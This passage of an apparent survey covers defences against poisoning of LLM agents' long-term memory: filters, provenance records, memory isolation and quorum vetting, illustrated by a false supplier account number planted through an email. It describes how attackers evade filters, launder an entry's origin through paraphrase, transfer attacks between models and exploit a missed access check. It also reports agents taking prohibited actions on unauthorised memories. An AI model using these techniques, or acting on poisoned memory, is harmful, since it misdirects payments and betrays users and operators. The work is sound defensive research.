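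The effect of false alarms depends on how the operator handles them. If a person spends two minutes on each alert, the review takes about seven hours and finds nine or ten poisoned entries. If the system silently drops every flagged entry, the agent loses 2% of its genuine notes, which might be acceptable for restaurant preferences but not for patients' allergies. An operator can also limit reviews to entries that could do serious damage. If 300 of the 10,000 writes concern payments, reviewers will see only about six false alarms.

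The published tests are a poor guide to false alarms in practice. Two-thirds of the entries accepted in Sunil and colleagues' test were poisoned, but the workload consisted largely of attacks, so this figure can't be used to estimate the rate in ordinary use. Deshmukh and Das note in *MemShield* that existing defences do not guarantee a limit on false alarms that still holds when the operator changes the underlying model. The two trust-score runs show how much a change of model could matter, since the same design rejected everything with one model and gave 54 poisoned entries the maximum trust score with another.

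### Attackers who practise

High detection rates also give less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a detector catches each poisoned entry 95% of the time and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 10 entries gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and for 45 entries it is about 90%. A real attacker can improve these odds by testing drafts privately until one passes, because many of these filters are public or easy to imitate.

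Attacks developed on a cheaper model can also work against a larger one. Those that Das and colleagues optimised against GPT-5-mini succeeded against GPT-5, without further changes, in 70% of trials with searched conversations but in none with Mem0. GPT-5 had no defence in this test, and nobody in these studies ran a similar search against a good auditor. That experiment would be more informative than another test with fixed attacks.

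An attacker can get past a search for commands with polite wording, defeat a comparison between memories by flooding the system with similar entries, and build up a trust score through good behaviour. Evading all these checks at once is harder. The similar entries might defeat A-MemGuard, for example, but leave a suspicious pattern in the records of who wrote what and when. MemShield looks for such patterns on the grounds that coordinated attacks show up in these records even when each text looks normal. Detectors of fake profiles in recommender systems use the same kind of clue.

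The best argument for filtering is that it can stop many poisoning attempts without making the agent useless. In the Trojan Hippo comparison, the auditor blocked nearly all the prepared attacks and reduced usefulness by at most eight points on every model except Claude. Most of the attempts that researchers have found on the public web are also crude, which makes them the easiest for a filter to catch. Blocking them is worthwhile even if a skilled attacker could still get through.

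Operators can also run filters on entries already in the store. When an operator learns of a new attack, it can search every old entry for the same pattern, and one confirmed case can lead it to others from the same page or account. A detector with many false alarms is most useful here, because the operator can stop the agent from using flagged entries for payments and outgoing messages while someone checks them, then restore the genuine ones.

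## Provenance tracking: proofs and tests

A false account number looks just like a genuine one, so the text of the note about Holt Packaging gives a filter little basis for telling them apart. The number's origin is more informative. *Provenance* is a record of where an entry came from, who caused the agent to write it and how it has changed since. Software that keeps this record can stop the purchasing assistant from paying into an account supplied by a stranger, however convincing the note is.

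### What a useful record contains

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) attaches six fields to every memory. The table shows their values for a version of the Holt attack that starts with an email.

| Field | Value for the Holt note |
|---|---|
| Content | "Holt Packaging: account 4471" |
| Source | An email from outside the company |
| Trust level | External |
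| History | The assistant summarised the email on 3 March |
| Risk labels | Payment details |
| Derived from outside content | Yes |

Each note in a shared memory also needs to include the name of the user whose session produced it. Similarly, naming a login's owner helped agents avoid using the wrong login.

The agent's software has to fill in every field of the record except the content. If the model filled them in, a sender could claim in an email to be from the finance department, and the model might copy that claim into the record. In Xu and colleagues' design, the words "user-confirmed" in a note have no effect unless the software recorded an actual confirmation, and a note with missing fields gets the lowest trust level.

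The history field also helps with cleanup, because without a history an operator can't tell which entries to remove. Lin and colleagues cite a study of an agent that kept turning its experience into new skills. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### From an email to a payment

Here is how the false account number could reach a payment:

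1. A stranger emails a new account number for Holt, and the software labels the email as external.
2. In the same session, a buyer called Dana tells the assistant that she wants recycled board from Holt. The assistant condenses both messages into one note: "Holt Packaging: recycled board, account 4471."
3. Three weeks later, someone in accounts asks the assistant to pay a Holt invoice. It retrieves the note and fills in account 4471.

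If the store keeps only the note's text, the email's label disappears at step 2, and the number looks as reliable as Dana's own request. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that checking the wording at retrieval cannot recover a source that the summary dropped. Agents without a memory feature have the same problem. Dabirsiaghi notes that in every long session, a coding agent eventually has to summarise its whole conversation, trusted and untrusted text together.

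The standard remedy is to give anything derived from several sources the lowest trust level among them. Xu and colleagues apply this to each claim $q$ in a note:

$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_{o \,\in\, \text{supp}(q)} \text{auth}(o)$$

Here $\text{supp}(q)$ is the set of sources that support the claim, and $\text{auth}$ is the trust level, which only a recorded confirmation for the same user, target and type of action can raise. Under their policy, the assistant may read and mention external information, but a payment requires information that the user has confirmed. The assistant can therefore report that an email gave the account number 4471, but it can't send money to that account.

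If the system applies the rule to whole notes, Dana's preference for recycled board would also become external, because it shares a note with the stranger's number, and the assistant would have to ask her again before placing an order. Tracking each claim separately avoids this, but the software must then work out which source supports which claim. Even then, the rule can be too strict. If a note combines Holt's genuine account number from the company ledger with an email quoting the same number, the email lowers the trust level of a correct claim.

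### Measuring lost authority

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often consolidation gives a claim more authority than its source had. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something, such as where they live. In the other, the same claim comes only from a source that lacks the authority to settle it, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. The claim may be true in both, but only the user's statement permits the agent to act on it, for instance by updating the user's profile.

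The team tested seven ways of writing memories, five of them adapted from commercial or open-source products, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorised claims were stored as if they were facts, preferences or rules. The remaining combination stored none of these claims. On average, the systems left out 74% of the unauthorised claims, stored 8% with their limits intact and stored 18% with too much authority. About two-thirds of the stored claims had therefore gained authority.

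Better instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the team told a simple memory writer to keep the claim, it gave the claim too much authority in 56% of cases. When the team also told it to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed, the figure fell to 10%.

In the next test, an agent received the claim directly, along with a task that depended on it. The table shows the results averaged across seven models.

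| What the agent received | Prohibited actions taken | Permitted actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| A label with the lowest trust in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The bare claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
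| The described claim and a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the bare claim, agents acted about equally often whether or not they had permission. The lowest-trust label made them safer only because they stopped doing nearly everything, including what the user wanted. Correct labels for individual claims blocked most prohibited actions without stopping agents from doing what the user wanted. But the labels work only if the agent obeys them, and GPT-5.4 mini took 33% of the prohibited actions when it had the bare claim with a correct label.

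Zhan and colleagues then automated the labelling. A model identified the message that supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into a label. Prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while successful permitted actions went from 139 to 140. The conversations followed fixed templates, so this result doesn't show how the model would handle text written to mislead it.

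Describing a note's source in words works poorly, perhaps because models respond more to how certain the note sounds than to its stated source. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave five models a false claim that an employee called Alice had administrator access. When the claim was a flat statement, the models granted 81% of her requests, and crediting it to an official "system of record" made no difference. When the note called it a rumour, four of the five granted none. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, turned a tentative remark about Alice into a flat statement in every test. Naming a login's owner worked better in the experiments on shared logins.

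### Enforcing the record outside the model

Xu and colleagues use software that compares the trust level of the memory behind an action with the level the action requires, and blocks the action if the trust is too low. This way, they don't rely on the model to respect a label. In the main tests, the software stopped every unauthorised action and allowed every confirmed one.

Perfect scores were likely in those tests because every legitimate high-risk task came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so the software only had to read the right field. The tests with damaged records are more informative. When 20% of the provenance information was missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 81%. When the team forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

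Memory was sometimes corrupted even when attacks rarely led to harmful actions. In one set of tests with a small model, only 8% of attacks led to a harmful action, but 99% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history or as an established procedure.

### Authority bound to origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, presents a similar system called TMA-NM, along with a formal argument for why the record must start when the agent first stores something. An attacker can hide an untrusted origin in three ways:

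- The agent paraphrases the attacker's text into its own note.
- A trusted tool repeats the attacker's text, as when the company's contact directory returns a number it copied from an email.
- Several untrusted pages make the same claim, so that it appears to have independent support.

TMA-NM labels each entry by the channel it arrived through. The user's messages and the output of trusted tools can support consequential actions such as payments. The agent's own notes can inform its answers. Untrusted content can't authorise any consequential action. Anything derived from untrusted content is also untrusted, including the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

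Information from outside would be nearly useless if it could never gain authority, so TMA-NM has two exceptions. It allows an action if at least two independent trusted sources support the value, or if the user authorises that specific action. The sources must belong to separate organisations or administrative domains and must not draw on the same data. For Holt, they could be the company's ledger and a confirmation from the bank. In an ablation test, removing the two-source exception left attack success at zero but reduced the share of useful tasks completed from 96% to 77%.

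#### What the model checker covered

Louck modelled the system in TLA+, a language for specifying software, and checked the model with a program called TLC. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two trusted sources. TLC examined all 3,270 reachable states and found none in which untrusted content authorised a consequential action without the required support.

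The same method revealed failures in other designs. If the system evaluates an entry by its wording, or by a derivation record that paraphrasing can break, an attack takes only three steps: store untrusted text, have the agent paraphrase it, and wait for the agent to act. Removing the origin label when the entry is written also makes an attack possible.

Three slots and two sessions are far fewer than any real assistant has. To extend the result, Louck used TLC to check that no single step breaks a safety condition, starting from every state of the model that satisfies the condition, including states the system could never reach. Louck then argues by hand that each step is safe regardless of the number of slots or sessions. The argument is plausible, since paraphrasing an entry never changes its origin label in any slot, but TLC checked only the small model.

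The TLC check also assumed that the labels were correct. It did not test whether a real email system identifies outside messages correctly, or whether two supposedly independent sources copy from the same database.

Louck then tested TMA-NM with eight language models. Attacks that hid their origin succeeded 68% of the time both without a defence and with a system that scored content, and 47% of the time with one that tracked derivation. None succeeded against TMA-NM, in 192 trials for each of the three methods. Since the system assigned the labels correctly and applied a fixed rule, this mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The comparison may also be unfair to some rival defences. Jiang and colleagues point out that Louck's version of one class of defence trusted everything in memory, which real systems of that kind need not do.

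TMA-NM's weak point is its trusted sources. When Louck simulated an attacker who controlled two independent sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring a third source stopped these attacks, but it also means more legitimate payments need the user's approval. TMA-NM also lets the agent read untrusted notes, so a false note can still bias its advice, which may be enough for a supplier who wants a good recommendation.

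### PerMIT's separate reader

PerMIT, built by Jiang and colleagues, goes further by hiding untrusted text from the agent altogether. One language model, the protected agent, talks to the user, plans and calls tools. A second, the reader, can search untrusted memory but can't call any tools. Ordinary software between them passes the agent an opaque handle, a reference such as "item 3" that reveals nothing about the text it stands for.

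The Holt payment would go like this:

1. The assistant checks the inbox. The software stores the emails as untrusted and gives the agent an acknowledgement, not their text.
2. Someone in accounts types a request to pay a Holt invoice. The agent asks the reader to find Holt's account number and receives "item 3". It would receive the same handle if the reader had found nothing, so even the success of the search tells it nothing about what is in memory.
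3. The agent calls the payment tool with "item 3" as the account. The software pauses the call and shows the exact number, its source and the original request.
4. If the person accepts, the software makes a new copy of the number, marks it as confirmed for payments and pays into exactly that account. If the person rejects it, no payment takes place.

The decision in step 4 is an *endorsement*, an explicit decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for a stated use. A language model can make this decision instead of a person. The agent can later reuse the number for payments without asking, but it has to ask again before using the number with another sensitive tool.

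This design fits tasks where the agent moves a value from one place to another without needing to understand it. Comparing suppliers is harder because the agent has to read their pages. The reader can write a summary, but the summary stays untrusted, and someone has to approve its text before the agent can see it.

### Action Integrity and Reasoning Integrity

Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design. *Action Integrity* limits what can reach a sensitive tool. If the agent calls tool $t$ for user $u$ with the value $v$, then:

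$$v \in T_u \quad \text{or} \quad (v,t) \in C_u$$

Here $T_u$ contains the exact values the user has typed, and $C_u$ contains the (value, tool) pairs the user has accepted, including any accepted during the current call. An attacker therefore can't get account 4471 into the payment tool unless the user types it or accepts it for payments.

*Reasoning Integrity* concerns influence on the agent's behaviour. Imagine two runs, $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, in which the user types the same things and the trusted memory, random choices and timing of events are the same. The untrusted memories can be completely different. Then:

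$$\text{DT}(\rho_1) = \text{DT}(\rho_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Beh}_P(\rho_1) = \text{Beh}_P(\rho_2)$$

$\text{DT}$ records everything the system displayed for review and everything the user decided, and $\text{Beh}_P$ is everything the protected agent did. If two runs have the same displays and decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both. An attacker can therefore influence the agent only by changing a display or a decision, and an investigator can later inspect both in the record.

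Both results assume that the software labels sources correctly, never alters stored entries and displays values faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that a person who accepts a value intends to use it with that tool. Reasoning Integrity doesn't require good decisions. It does assume that the attack doesn't affect what the user types, although a misleading display could. Neither result covers information that leaks through timing or an attacker who has taken over the software.

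The proofs of the single-user core are written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, and they hold for runs of any length. They are stronger evidence than the check of TMA-NM's small model. The full treatment of batch approvals and the results about PerMIT's community tier, where users share endorsements, are proved only on paper. Lean also can't show that a finished product behaves like the model, so a bug like the one in the email-blocking rule could still let attacks through.

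MINJA's attacker is an ordinary user who poisons a shared memory by typing requests, so a system that trusts whatever any user types would trust the poison. Action Integrity avoids this by trusting only what the current user has typed or accepted. A company that put all its employees' messages into one trusted pool would lose that protection.

### Results on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on the email attacks from Trojan Hippo Bench and varied who decided at the confirmation step. One version accepted every request, one always decided correctly, one used the agent's own model as the judge, and two used small Qwen models. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the usefulness score from the earlier comparison of filters.

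| Model | No defence | Accepts everything | Always correct | Own model | Qwen, 2B | Qwen, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% / 82 | 0% / 96 | 0% / 96 | 0% / 90 | 0% / 80 | 0% / 77 |
| GLM-5 | 10% / 67 | 10% / 91 | 0% / 91 | 0% / 87 | 0% / 77 | 0% / 78 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80% / 54 | 10% / 90 | 0% / 90 | 0% / 89 | 0% / 67 | 0% / 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20% / 99 | 0% / 86 | 0% / 86 | 0% / 79 | 0% / 73 | 0% / 80 |

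The attack success rate was still 0–10% when every request was accepted. This may be partly because the reader often returned clean text or refused to cooperate with the attack, so the confirmation step didn't always involve a harmful value.

This also limits what the zeros in the last three columns show. With Claude and GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded even when PerMIT accepted everything, so the judges had no successful attacks to prevent. With GLM-5 and Kimi, a rate of 10% means about two successful attacks each, if these figures come from 20 cases like the others in the benchmark. The evidence that the judges can stop attacks therefore comes from about four cases. Even 0 successes in 20 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The team did not search for attacks designed to fool the judges and names this as an open question.

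The Holt attack would probably succeed much more often than Trojan Hippo against a judge that accepts everything. Trojan Hippo needs the assistant to send a message nobody asked for, whereas paying an invoice requires an account number anyway. If the false number is the only one in memory, the reader will return it and the judge will approve it.

The loss of usefulness depended heavily on the judge. With Kimi as the agent, the usefulness score was 90 when the judge's decisions were all correct, 89 when Kimi was its own judge, and 50 when the judge was the larger of the two Qwen models, which wrongly rejected 32% of legitimate requests. A larger judge was not reliably better. Across all seven models tested, the agent's own model wrongly rejected 3–14% of legitimate requests, compared with 5–34% for the Qwen models.

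PerMIT was more useful than the undefended assistant with Claude, GLM-5 and Kimi, but its reader also searches memory differently, and better searching may explain the gain. GPT-5.4 already scored 99 without a defence, and its score fell 13 points even with perfect decisions.

### Correct records of false information

A provenance record can be accurate even when the information is wrong. If a criminal takes over Holt's real mailbox and emails a false account number, the record will correctly show Holt's mailbox as the source. PerMIT would still require approval, but the source shown on the screen would make the number look more convincing. PerMIT also treats pasted text as untrusted and typed text as trusted, so a clerk who retypes the number from a forged letter bypasses the check.

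Accurate information can also become false over time. In another of Kwon's tests, a conversation mentioned that Alice was an administrator, and she later lost that role, but the memory system received no record of the change. The agent still granted 69% of her requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A source label would not have helped, because the original remark was genuine. A date might have helped if the agent had a reason to check old entries.

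A second source helped much more. When Kwon gave three models a staff directory along with the false memory, they made the right decision every time. Telling models to distrust memory, without giving them a directory, made them refer every decision to a human, even when the memory was correct. The directory in this test was always right, so the result shows that a good second source helps, but not how to find one. TMA-NM's requirement for two independent sources follows the same logic. For bank details, it should work better than asking a person who can't check the number.

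Approving a correct value can also lead to a wrong payment, because PerMIT's approvals apply to a value and a tool, not to a whole transaction. If someone approves another supplier's genuine account number, the agent could later use it to pay Holt without asking. TMA-NM avoids this by tying a user's approval to one payment, including the amount, but it has to ask more often. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) considers a related problem, in which every step is acceptable by itself but the steps together break a rule.

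### Approval by habit

Under PerMIT, whether an attack on memory succeeds depends on one decision. If a clerk approves 95% of requests without reading them, the confirmation step will stop at most one in 20 poisoned payments. A single mistaken approval also lets the agent reuse the false account for later invoices.

Evidence from other kinds of agents suggests that careless approval is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, approval was automatic, for example because users had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. These are reported problems, so they can't show how often people approve bad requests in general. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study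 of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust in the agent.

PerMIT could produce the same habit. In tests with three of the models, it required a decision about once per task, and almost all requests in ordinary use would be legitimate. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how much time people would spend on these decisions or how many mistakes they would make. A language model doesn't get tired, but it is no better able than the clerk to tell whether account 4471 belongs to Holt.

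A company could get people to consider each approval request more carefully by asking only about consequential actions and showing what has changed. A clerk who sees only "Pay account 4471?" may approve it quickly. If the message also shows that Holt's last twelve payments went to a different account, and that the new number came from an email three weeks ago, the clerk has a reason to phone Holt on a number the company already had.

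## Memory isolation: tests and costs

*Memory isolation* means restricting which users, agents or tasks can write to or read from a memory store. It can keep the note about account 4471 away from the people who pay invoices, but it doesn't help anyone discover that the account is false.

### How far one entry can travel

Suppose the purchasing assistant serves 200 people. If each person has a separate store, and the software opens only that store when the assistant works for them, a poisoned entry reaches one person. If each team of ten shares a store instead, the entry reaches ten people.

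A company can also keep everyone's entries in one database, label each with its owner, and filter every search by that label. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, puts the filter in the database query, which returns only entries saved under the requesting agent's identifier. If all 200 people use the assistant under one agent identifier, a search can still return anyone's entries, so the filter has to distinguish people. A filter by user limits a poisoned entry to one person while it works, but any search that skips the filter exposes the entry to all 200.

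Permissions can also separate reading from writing. In MemoryPlugin's *shared buckets*, a viewer can only read, a contributor can also add memories and change their own, and an editor can change anyone's. New members are contributors by default, so they can add a poisoned entry that everyone reads but can't rewrite a colleague's. If the company makes five people contributors and the rest viewers, a poisoned entry still reaches all 200, but only those five people's sessions can introduce it.

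To compare these designs, assume that each person who can write has a 1% chance per month of causing the assistant to store a poisoned entry, independently of everyone else. With $S$ stores, each with $w$ writers and $r$ readers, the expected number of people exposed is:

$$S \times r \times (1 - 0.99^{w})$$

| Design | People one entry can reach | Expected number exposed per month | Chance that anyone is exposed |
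|---|---|---|---|
| One open store | 200 | 173 | 87% |
| 20 team stores | 10 | 19 | 87% |
| 200 private stores | 1 | 2 | 87% |
| One store, five writers | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Splitting the store limits the damage each poisoned entry can do, but not the chance that an attacker gets one in somewhere. Limiting who can write to memory reduces that chance, but everyone is exposed when it fails. Private stores help against the Holt attack because the designer who opened the malicious page doesn't pay invoices. They help less if the attacker can get someone in accounts to open it.

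### Collaborative Memory's access rules

Large companies need an arrangement between one open memory store and 200 private ones. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases access on two sets of permissions that can change over time. One set records which agents each person may use, and the other records which resources, such as databases, each agent may use. Every note carries a fixed record of the agents and resources that contributed to it.

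Private notes stay with the user they came from. Agent $a$, working for user $u$ at time $t$, may read a shared note $m$ only if:

$$\mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t)$$

Under the left-hand condition, the user must currently have access to every agent that helped create the note. Under the right-hand condition, the agent must currently have access to every resource used to create the note. If a finance agent writes a note using the company ledger, a designer without access to that agent can't get the note through another agent. If someone in accounts moves to another department and loses access to the finance agent, its old notes no longer appear in their results.

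Separate policies control what goes into private and shared memory. In the experiments, a language model could redact, anonymise or paraphrase notes before saving them. When five simulated users asked questions about news articles, shared memory reduced database calls by up to 61% compared with isolated memories, while average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, the team granted and later withdrew permissions, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that language models may still occasionally breach a policy.

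None of these tests involved poisoning, and the read rule could even help poisoned notes spread. The rule restricts a note based on the ledger to people whose agents can use the ledger, but it lets almost everyone read a note based on a public web page, since most agents can open web pages. The false Holt account could therefore spread further than the genuine one.

### A path that skipped the check

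Access rules protect a memory store only if every route into it applies them. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, using their own commercial memory service, MemClaw, where customers divide their agents into groups called fleets.

On 30 May 2026, the team planted secrets meant for one fleet or one agent, then had 24 agents in four fleets search for them. Despite a fleet filter, searches returned the secret in 72 of 164 cases where the agent should not have seen it. They missed it in 4 of 28 cases where the agent was entitled to it. These searches used a key with access to the whole customer account, so the 44% leak rate measures how well the filter worked and may not apply to agents with restricted keys. In a separate test, 80 searches by agents from other fleets found nothing.

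The clearer failure involved direct fetches. An agent needed trust level 2 to read another fleet's entries, but an agent at level 1 could fetch one by its identifier. The service identified the agent correctly, but the code for direct fetches checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer, not the agent's fleet or trust level.

The operator repaired this path the next day. In a new test, level-1 agents obtained none of 36 forbidden entries, and level-2 agents obtained all 36 that they were allowed to read. The repair covered direct fetches but not search results. Margalit and colleagues tested only one customer account, so they did not measure isolation between companies. They also built both the service and the test, so an independent replication would be stronger evidence, but their account is more believable because they published a flaw in their own product.

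The same tests showed that the service may block corrections. It rejects new entries that closely resemble existing ones, and it rejected 206 of 400 writes in a test of contradictory facts, partly because the test reused similar wording. "Holt's account is 4471" and "Holt's account is 8820" are almost identical, so the service might discard the true number as a duplicate of the false one. When it accepted both entries, the newer one replaced the older in all 90 cases. This lets a correction replace a false entry, but it also lets an attacker replace a true one. Operators therefore need to control who can replace entries as well as who can add them.

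### Where to check ownership

*MemLeak* (Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), as described by Lin and colleagues, traced leaks between synthetic users to searches of a shared memory store. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of retrieved content could each block the leaks.

These methods can fail in different ways. With partitions, a search can't reach another user's entries unless the software opens the wrong store. An owner filter has to run on every path, and a developer can miss one, as happened with MemClaw's direct fetch. A check on retrieved content runs last, so it can catch entries that slipped past an earlier filter. Used alone, it may leave the agent with nothing. If a search returns the five closest entries from 200 people's notes and all five belong to colleagues, the check removes them all, and the user's own note, ranked sixth, never reaches the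 agent. The check makes most sense as a backup to one of the other two methods.

Every method also depends on knowing who the user is. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, Lum and Zhang (2026) put the check in central software instead of leaving it to each agent. Their system treats an entry as private to the agent that wrote it if the sharing label is missing or malformed, and it exposed no private entries to other agents in 450 trials. But during development, using an agent's identifier in place of the user's mixed up different users' memories. The finished system still guesses the user when a request doesn't name one, starting with the most recently registered session. On a busy service, that session could belong to someone else, so refusing the request would be safer.

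### What users lose

The drawback of isolation is that people can't benefit from what colleagues' agents have learned. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured this loss with ShareMem, a system that shares general experience but keeps personal preferences in each user's own store. For example, an agent might learn from a shared entry to check the user's delivery address before placing an order, then look up the address in that user's memory.

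The table compares ShareMem with the same agents using only their own user's experience and preferences. The ranges cover four models.

| Benchmark | Task | Measure | Gain from sharing, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Using websites | Share of steps completed correctly | 2.35–4.10 |
| VitaBench 2.0 | Arranging deliveries, travel and in-store services | Average task success | 1.25–2.46 |
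| MemoryCode | Writing code to a user's rules | Score out of 100 | 0.16–2.91 |

These gains are modest, and they shrink when the user's own agent already has relevant experience. In the main Mind2Web test, no user had experience of the website in their task, and sharing raised one model's success rate from 43.1% to 47.2%. The gain fell to 1.3 points when users had relevant experience for about half the tasks, and it disappeared at 99%. Isolation probably makes little difference to a long-serving buyer, but a new employee could lose useful help.

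When Hu and colleagues also let agents see other users' preferences, labelled with their owners and marked as hints, average success was lower than with ShareMem for every model on both benchmarks that include preferences. According to a language-model audit, agents wrongly applied another user's preference in about 3.4% of the failed tasks examined, despite the labels and explicit instructions. Keeping preferences private therefore seems to improve performance too.

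Hu and colleagues tested the effect of bad experience by replacing human demonstrations with agents' own attempts, including the mistakes. ShareMem's success rate on Mind2Web fell from 46.6% to 40.7%, while the rate with separate memories fell from 41.9% to 40.4%. Ordinary errors therefore cut the benefit of sharing from 4.7 percentage points to 0.3. Deliberate poisoning, which they did not test, could do more damage.

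ShareMem also merges similar lessons. In three coding tests, this left between 1 and 40 shared entries, compared with more than 460 when the system only added entries. A person could review 40 entries in an afternoon, but with so few, a poisoned entry could turn up in a large share of everyone's tasks.

Strict access rules can also withhold information people are entitled to. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) describes a system that uses a memory only when everyone in the conversation was present when the memory was formed. If Dana and a colleague each tell the assistant about Holt's delivery schedule in private, it can't use either memory in a chat with both of them. The system doesn't try to work out what both people know because, according to the paper, that would risk a leak. In *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, some systems refused authorised users, while others withheld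 a protected record but confirmed its type.

### What isolation cannot stop

Content that an agent reads for a user can still poison that user's private memory store. Pulipaka and colleagues showed this by planting false memories in ChatGPT and Claude.

Dividing one person's memory by subject might help a little. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* found that fixed divisions reduced leakage between subjects in six of seven models. This could keep a false travel preference out of medical advice, but the false Holt account would be stored under "suppliers", where the agent would look when making a payment.

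Isolation can't stop a trusted member from poisoning a team store, because that person has permission to write there. An attacker who takes over the member's account and an honest colleague whose agent copies a bad page both have the same permission. Origin labels can help with the copied page, but they can't show that a colleague is lying.

A saved entry can also spread to more users later. A false note in Dana's private store affects only Dana until the assistant promotes it to the team's memory. Lin and colleagues describe a defence, MAPLE-Guard, that checks entries both when an agent first writes them and when they are promoted. A language model's judgement isn't enough to decide what to share, because even leading models did not reliably restrict information to authorised users in *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026).

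### Defaults for different information

Because isolation protects secrets better than it protects accuracy, the right default depends on what an entry contains.

| Information | Who reads it by default | Who writes it by default | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private facts, such as a home address | One user | That user's sessions | Poison in content the agent reads |
| Team procedures, such as how to approve an invoice | The team | A few named maintainers | A dishonest or careless maintainer |
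| Public knowledge, such as a supplier's opening hours | Everyone | Reviewers who check the source | One false entry reaches everyone |

People disagree about what is sensitive, so private facts should stay private unless their owner decides otherwise. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) bases its privacy test on individual survey answers, so the same type of fact can be private for one simulated user but not for another.

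Team procedures are worth sharing, but they can expose private details. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns a scientist's preferred crystallography settings and saves them in the research group's shared playbook. The settings could reveal the direction of unpublished work to anyone who asks what the group is doing. A maintainer should therefore check a procedure for private details as well as errors. Some products, such as Letta's *Shared memory*, already keep an agent's own memory apart from repositories that belong to the organisation and hold team conventions.

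A company should not let every agent add to its store of public knowledge, even though that knowledge needs no secrecy, because it comes from sources that strangers can write to and has the largest audience. Holt's opening hours can go in this store after a quick check, but its bank account number should not, even if Holt prints it on its website.

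## Vetting shared memory by many users: theory and simulation

If only a few reviewers can add to a company's store of public knowledge, the store grows only as fast as they can work. The company could instead let any user propose an entry and wait until enough others have checked it. The *quorum* is the number of separate endorsements a shared entry needs before agents trust it without further checks.

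A quorum is useful only if the endorsements come from different people who each have some chance of noticing a mistake. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how to tell whether different accounts belong to different people, mostly in file-sharing networks. Much of that work applies to agent memory because it doesn't depend on what the accounts are voting on.

### One person with many accounts

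Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether computers that know each other only through messages can tell how many separate parties they are dealing with. The model is generous to the defender, since every message arrives, encryption works and nobody can flood the network. But there is no central authority to vouch for anyone. Two accounts can then prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

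- An attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate user can pass as 100 users, because the test has to be easy enough for the weakest user to pass.
- If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can reuse one computer and create any number of accounts.
- If $q$ existing accounts can admit a new one by vouching for it, an attacker who controls $q$ accounts can admit as many more as they like.
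- If honest users don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even the weakest attacker can obtain one account for every $q$ honest users. With 30 honest users and three vouchers per newcomer, that is 10 accounts.

A system avoids all four problems only if everyone has similar resources, everyone tests all accounts at the same moment, and each newcomer has more vouchers than there are attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

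The result does not rule out quorums inside a company, whose staff directory is a central authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations run under agreed rules, and open environments with no authority over everyone. One organisation can count its employees, and a group of organisations can do so if each vouches honestly for its own staff. In an open environment, a quorum may be able to count only accounts, and the suspected Sybil reviewers in the ERC-8004 registry suggest that one party can control many of them.

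Some systems depend on an authority in ways that aren't obvious. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisations that allocate those addresses. A memory service that allows one account per phone number would similarly depend on how easily people can get phone numbers.

### Trusted starting points

A reputation system could try to discount fake accounts by looking at who trusts whom. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved a limit on this approach in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. As Traupman explains in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, a system is open to Sybil attacks if relabelling the accounts would leave its scores unchanged.

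This is because an attacker could copy the whole network, creating one fake account for each real one and giving the fake accounts the same trust links to each other. The copy of the most trusted account would then have the same position among the fake accounts as the original has among the real ones. A system that scores accounts only by the pattern of links must give both the same score.

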